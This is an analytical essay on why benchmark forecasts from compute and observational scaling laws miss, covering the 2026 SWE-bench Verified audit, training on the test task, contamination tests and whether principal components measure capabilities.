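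### What the 2026 audit did to SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped recommending the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions.

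The flawed tests could explain why everyone overestimated the best score. They affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%, 3 points above the best result of 2025. Before the audit, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and doubted that the faults were holding scores near 80%. The audit weakens that argument but doesn't overturn it, because a test that rejects some correct fixes can still accept others. Epoch AI also found that the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems.

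Training exposure has the opposite effect, because a model that has memorized the published fix can pass a test that would reject a different, equally correct one. The rise to 97% by September 2026 is hard to explain without some exposure, unless newer models have become very good at guessing what the hidden tests require or the test files have been repaired. The maintainers have fixed some of the test files.

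The −6 residual on the best setup may partly reflect broken tests, and the +20 residual on the simple setup may include some memorised answers. Nobody has published the January 2026 scores with the faulty problems removed, so the size of either effect is unknown. The older models in the fit took the same flawed test, which lowered the curve as well as the outcome, but flaws that affect mostly hard problems lower a score of 80% much more than a score of 30%.

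According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, a METR review found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

### Forecasts from the Epoch index

Few people have published forecasts that use a capability index in the same two-step way. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of 2026. She took that to mean a score of about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

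The first step looks close so far. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so it could pass 169 before the deadline. The second step will be a more informative test of the index because it depends on the curve linking the index to one benchmark.

Cotra also forecast a METR time horizon of 24 hours, but she didn't derive that forecast from the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scale to METR's time horizons. It predicted held-out models well, but all of those models already existed when they fitted it.

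## Why do some errors fall mostly on one side?

Errors fall on one side when developers change their training recipes in the same direction, because every forecast relies on new models resembling old ones. Whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on the benchmark. At about the same training compute, Llama 3 does worse than Llama 2 on commonsense tests but better at programming, so a compute curve fitted on Llama 2 overestimates Llama 3's commonsense scores and underestimates its programming scores. The best-tested explanation for the gains is that developers now train base models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

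### Where the error enters

An observational scaling law links training compute to components (the compute link) and components to target score (the score link). A forecast that starts from training compute depends on both links, while one that starts from a model's measured benchmark scores depends only on the score link.

Suppose an older family's line gives the components $\hat{S}_m$ for a new model, and the model's real components are $S_m$. If its accuracy on the target is $Y_m$, the miss of the compute forecast, before the sigmoid turns it into points, splits into two parts:

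$$\sigma^{-1}(Y_m) - \beta^{\top}\hat{S}_m - \alpha = \underbrace{\beta^{\top}(S_m - \hat{S}_m)}_{\text{compute link}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{-1}(Y_m) - \beta^{\top}S_m - \alpha}_{\text{score link}}$$

For example, suppose the older family's line forecasts a score of 50% from the new model's compute, the model's measured components give a forecast of 65%, and its actual score is 68%. The compute forecast is 18 points too low and the component forecast only 3. The new family turns compute into ability more efficiently, but the relation between its benchmark scores has hardly changed.

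If the developer trained the model on problems like those in the target and on nothing that helps with the inputs, the components keep the values the old line predicted. Both forecasts are then 50%, which is 18 points too low.

In the 2024 registered test, the compute curves' errors were two to three times as large as the component formulas' errors, so most of the curves' error seems to have come from the compute link.

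### The same compute, different strengths

Ruan and colleagues' published data include three later models trained with slightly less compute than Llama-2 70B. The table covers the six input benchmarks that have scores for all four models.

| | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen1.5-32B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²³ operations) | 8.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| MMLU | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.743 | 0.764 |
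| HellaSwag | 0.873 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.857 |
| Winogrande | 0.837 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| XWinograd | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.796 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.562 |
| HumanEval | 0.299 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.268 |

All three later models score below Llama-2 70B on HellaSwag, Winogrande and XWinograd. On the other benchmarks, whether they score above or below it depends on the model family. Yi-34B has the highest MMLU score and the lowest HumanEval score of the four models, while Llama-3 8B scores below Llama-2 70B on MMLU and above it on HumanEval.

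HumanEval is a small test, and the gap between the two Llama models is 14 problems, with one solving 63 and the other 49. If the two scores were independent samples, that gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The gap is more believable because Qwen1.5-32B, with similar compute, solved 69.

### More training text per parameter

Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama-2 70B. The scaled compute figure corrects for such long training, so we can use it to test directly how much the extra text matters.

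The next table shows forecasts for Llama-3 8B from a straight line between Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows the same calculation with scaled compute for all three models.

| Benchmark | Forecast from raw compute | Residual, raw compute | Residual, scaled compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1% | −1.6 | +4.8 |
| HellaSwag | 86.7% | −4.7 | −2.3 |
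| Winogrande | 83.1% | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| XWinograd | 82.0% | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.5% | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| HumanEval | 28.7% | +9.7 | +13.9 |

The correction removes about half of the shortfall on HellaSwag and 40% of it on Winogrande. The rest may come from model size, since the four models in the earlier table rank in order of parameter count on both tests. On MMLU the error changes sign, though its new size is uncertain. Llama-2 13B scored about 3 points above the straight line, so a curved fit would probably put Llama-3 8B only a point or two above the forecast.

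Extra text per parameter can't explain the programming result, because the correction makes that residual larger.

### Better or different data

Code Llama is a nearly controlled test of how training text affects benchmark scores. Meta started from Llama-2 7B and trained it on about half a trillion more tokens, mostly code. Training compute rose by 26%, so any curve based on compute predicts a small gain on every benchmark. HumanEval rose from 0.128 to 0.335, while MMLU fell from 0.438 to 0.311 and HellaSwag from 0.777 to 0.608.

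In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fitted decision-tree models to predict how 92 open base models score on each benchmark. They first used only the number of parameters and training tokens, then added features of the architecture and data, such as the type of layer normalisation and the share of code, web pages or books in the training text. Because few developers release their training text, the researchers also estimated its make-up by sampling 5,000 to 10,000 passages from each model with an empty prompt and sorting them by type.

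The table gives mean absolute errors, in points, for some of the benchmarks. Lambada tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Parameters and tokens only | With data and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-C | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The added features cut the error by 3% to 28% across all twelve benchmarks. The fits suggest that the best balance between language and programming tasks comes at 15% to 25% code, and that a larger share of web text goes with lower truthfulness scores.

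These gains are consistent but modest, and they give little evidence about whether predictions for later models tend to be too high or too low. The cross-validation did not split models by date, and the average error does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Liu and colleagues also designed the method to interpolate within a range that ends at 3 trillion training tokens, while Llama 3 used 15 trillion.

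### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a score by training on the kind of task a benchmark uses, without including its questions. Qwen, for example, mixes instruction data into pretraining, and Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3 partly by checking benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from contamination.

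They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. The comparison used this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute and $r$ is the score from guessing. Below the threshold $c_e$, models only guess. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

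Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and retested them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both tests.

They also varied the format of the questions. The usual versions of HellaSwag and ARC-C are cloze tests, which don't list the options and instead check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. In MMLU, each question lists four options and the model picks one.

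| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after fine-tuning all models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-C, cloze | 0.1 | |
| ARC-C, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps below 2 points is statistically significant. The newer models' lead on these knowledge and commonsense tests therefore depends on the multiple-choice format, and they don't seem to know much more than older models with the same compute.

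In a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the older models. These scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning, close to the lead of the newer models. Fine-tuning all the models again removed the difference.

The result also matters for family efficiency, the reason an observational scaling law needs a separate line for each family. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three families followed similar curves against compute. On MMLU and GSM8K, at least, much of the apparent difference in efficiency seems to come from how much each family was trained for the test.

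Older models that only guess also bias forecasts. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. A curve fitted to models that weren't fine-tuned therefore places the rise too late and underestimates the scores of newer models near the threshold.

The fine-tuned scores still rose with compute, so the gap did not close merely because every model had reached the top of the test. But the study is limited as an explanation of later errors, because its newest models date from May 2024, before reasoning models, and none of its benchmarks tests programming, where Llama-3 8B had its clearest lead. The original lead also still has value even if fine-tuning removes it, since a model that needs no fine-tuning is more useful to most people.

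### How task training affects component forecasts

Training on the test task raises some inputs and leaves others alone. Among the inputs that Ruan and colleagues used, MMLU is multiple-choice and GSM8K requires worked arithmetic, while HellaSwag and ARC-C are cloze tests. If a new model were 7.3 points better on MMLU and 19.1 points better on GSM8K and the same on everything else, its PC-1 would rise by

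$$0.45 \times 0.073 + 0.55 \times 0.191 \approx 0.14$$

Within the Llama-2 family, that rise corresponds to almost twice as much training compute.

A forecast can be too high or too low depending on what the developer trained for. The registered chain-of-thought formula for GSM8K leaves GSM8K out of the inputs and gives MMLU a weight of 5.03, so a gain of 7.3 points on MMLU raises the forecast by about 9 points near the middle of the curve. If the whole gain comes from skill at multiple-choice questions, the model is no better at arithmetic and the forecast is about 9 points too high. If the developer also trained on worked mathematics problems and the GSM8K score rises by 19 points, the forecast is about 10 points too low.

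The models of summer 2024 can't have scored 10 points above that formula's predictions on average, because its typical error was 8 points, or perhaps 9 for the new models alone. The new models' other input scores probably rose too, and the formula was fitted partly on small Qwen1.5 models, which had already trained on instruction data. The example still shows why a component forecast can be too high or too low after a change in training, even when every input score is correct.

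### Post-training aimed at mathematics and instructions

Post-training has the same effect as task data in pretraining, but compute estimates usually leave it out. The best evidence that post-training matters is that the capability boundaries moved most on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks it improves most.

The stability of the other four boundaries fits with the fine-tuning experiment. Most of the top models that set a boundary had probably already trained on similar tasks, so their performance should track compute regardless of their age. But the experiment used the same fine-tuning data for every model, while developers' own recipes for mathematics kept improving, which would explain why the MATH boundary continued to rise.

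Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, is a plausible reason for that improvement, but the evidence is circumstantial because the leaderboard data don't separate it from other kinds of post-training.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination could also push errors to one side. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Models released before the competition can't have trained on its questions, while later ones could have. They compared each model's AIME score $y$ with its score $m$ on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems:

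$$\text{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(m) + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{released after AIME}\} + \epsilon$$

If both scores are sigmoid functions of compute, their logits should lie on a straight line. A positive $\gamma$ means that later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, $\gamma$ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The estimate is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, so its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of leakage but did not rule out a modest amount.

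A significant result would have been hard to interpret too, because reinforcement learning on competition problems could raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores even if no AIME questions had leaked. The test could also miss a leak from AIME. All the models came out after MATH-500, and if later ones had trained on more of its questions, their inflated MATH-500 scores would make their predicted AIME scores too high.

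The cloze experiment is stronger evidence about MMLU. Newer models lost their advantage in cloze form, but that alone doesn't rule out leaks, because a model that had memorised the letter of each correct answer would lose its advantage too. However, newer models also gained a lead on ARC-C and HellaSwag when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those benchmarks as multiple-choice questions, a format in which the models are unlikely to have seen them. General skill with multiple-choice questions explains both results.

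### Noise and small numbers of families

Errors may sometimes fall mostly on one side by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues (2025), among others, as showing that scaling laws for benchmark scores are noisier and less reliable than those for training loss. Ordinary noise should push errors in both directions, but the 20 new models in the registered test came from only eight families, and predictions for related models tend to miss in the same direction.

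If each model's residual were an independent coin toss, 15 or more of the 20 would fall on the same side only about 4% of the time. If each of the eight families were a single coin toss instead, six or more would fall on the same side about 29% of the time. Six of eight is the same proportion as 15 of 20, but it is much weaker evidence of a bias.

Forecasts from compute can be wrong even when they use only one model family. Ruan and colleagues forecast performance from compute using only Qwen1.5 models on two tasks and only OPT models on two others. For each family, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on the other.

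### Are components capabilities or summaries?

The evidence on task training makes it less clear what PC-1 measures. Kearns (2025) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that principal components are poor measures of ability. Construct validity is a psychology term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Kearns makes three criticisms. Model scale affects every benchmark so strongly that the main component mostly reflects scale. Principal component analysis doesn't account for measurement error, so contamination and wrong answer keys affect the components. It also assigns as much variation as possible to each component in turn, which fits the observed benchmarks closely but generalises less well to new ones.

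The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which scale affects a set of capabilities, and these produce the benchmark scores with some error. Kearns fitted it to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. On tasks left out of the fit, it predicted scores more accurately than an observational scaling law did.

This is relevant evidence against principal components, but it doesn't test the forecasts in question, because the held-out items were tasks and a forecaster also needs to predict how later models will perform. The thesis has not gone through journal peer review. The claim that PC-1 stands in for scale is too strong if scale means compute, because model families with the same compute can differ widely in PC-1.

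Ruan and colleagues' own checks support part of the criticism. At reviewers' suggestion, they replaced principal components with non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows only positive weights. Like the original method, it gave interpretable components that rose smoothly with compute, but the components were different and two of them were correlated. The same table of scores can therefore yield more than one list of "capabilities". The weights also depend on the spread of the scores, since Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks before the analysis. A benchmark on which models' scores differ widely, such as GSM8K, gets more weight than a benchmark on which they are similar, such as TruthfulQA.

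### The case for components as predictors

Components can still predict well. As long as the relation between inputs and target holds for new models, PC-1 can be a useful input without being an ability inside the model, just as a barometer helps forecast storms without causing them.

That defence has good support. The component formulas predicted all seven registered targets better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues varied the cutoff between fitted and held-out models on the emergent tasks, and in seven of eight set-ups, predictions from three components had much lower overall error than those from compute or model size. Replacing the formulas with a causal account of training would require details of data and recipes that developers of closed models don't publish.

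Observational scaling laws are vulnerable because developers choose training data partly by its effect on MMLU and similar tests, which can change the inputs to a forecast without changing its target. A forecaster could reduce the problem by scoring MMLU in cloze form, since old and new models with the same compute then differ by less than a point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recommend cloze scoring, because it gives smoother and more predictable scaling. GSM8K, which has the largest weight in PC-1, has no such alternative.
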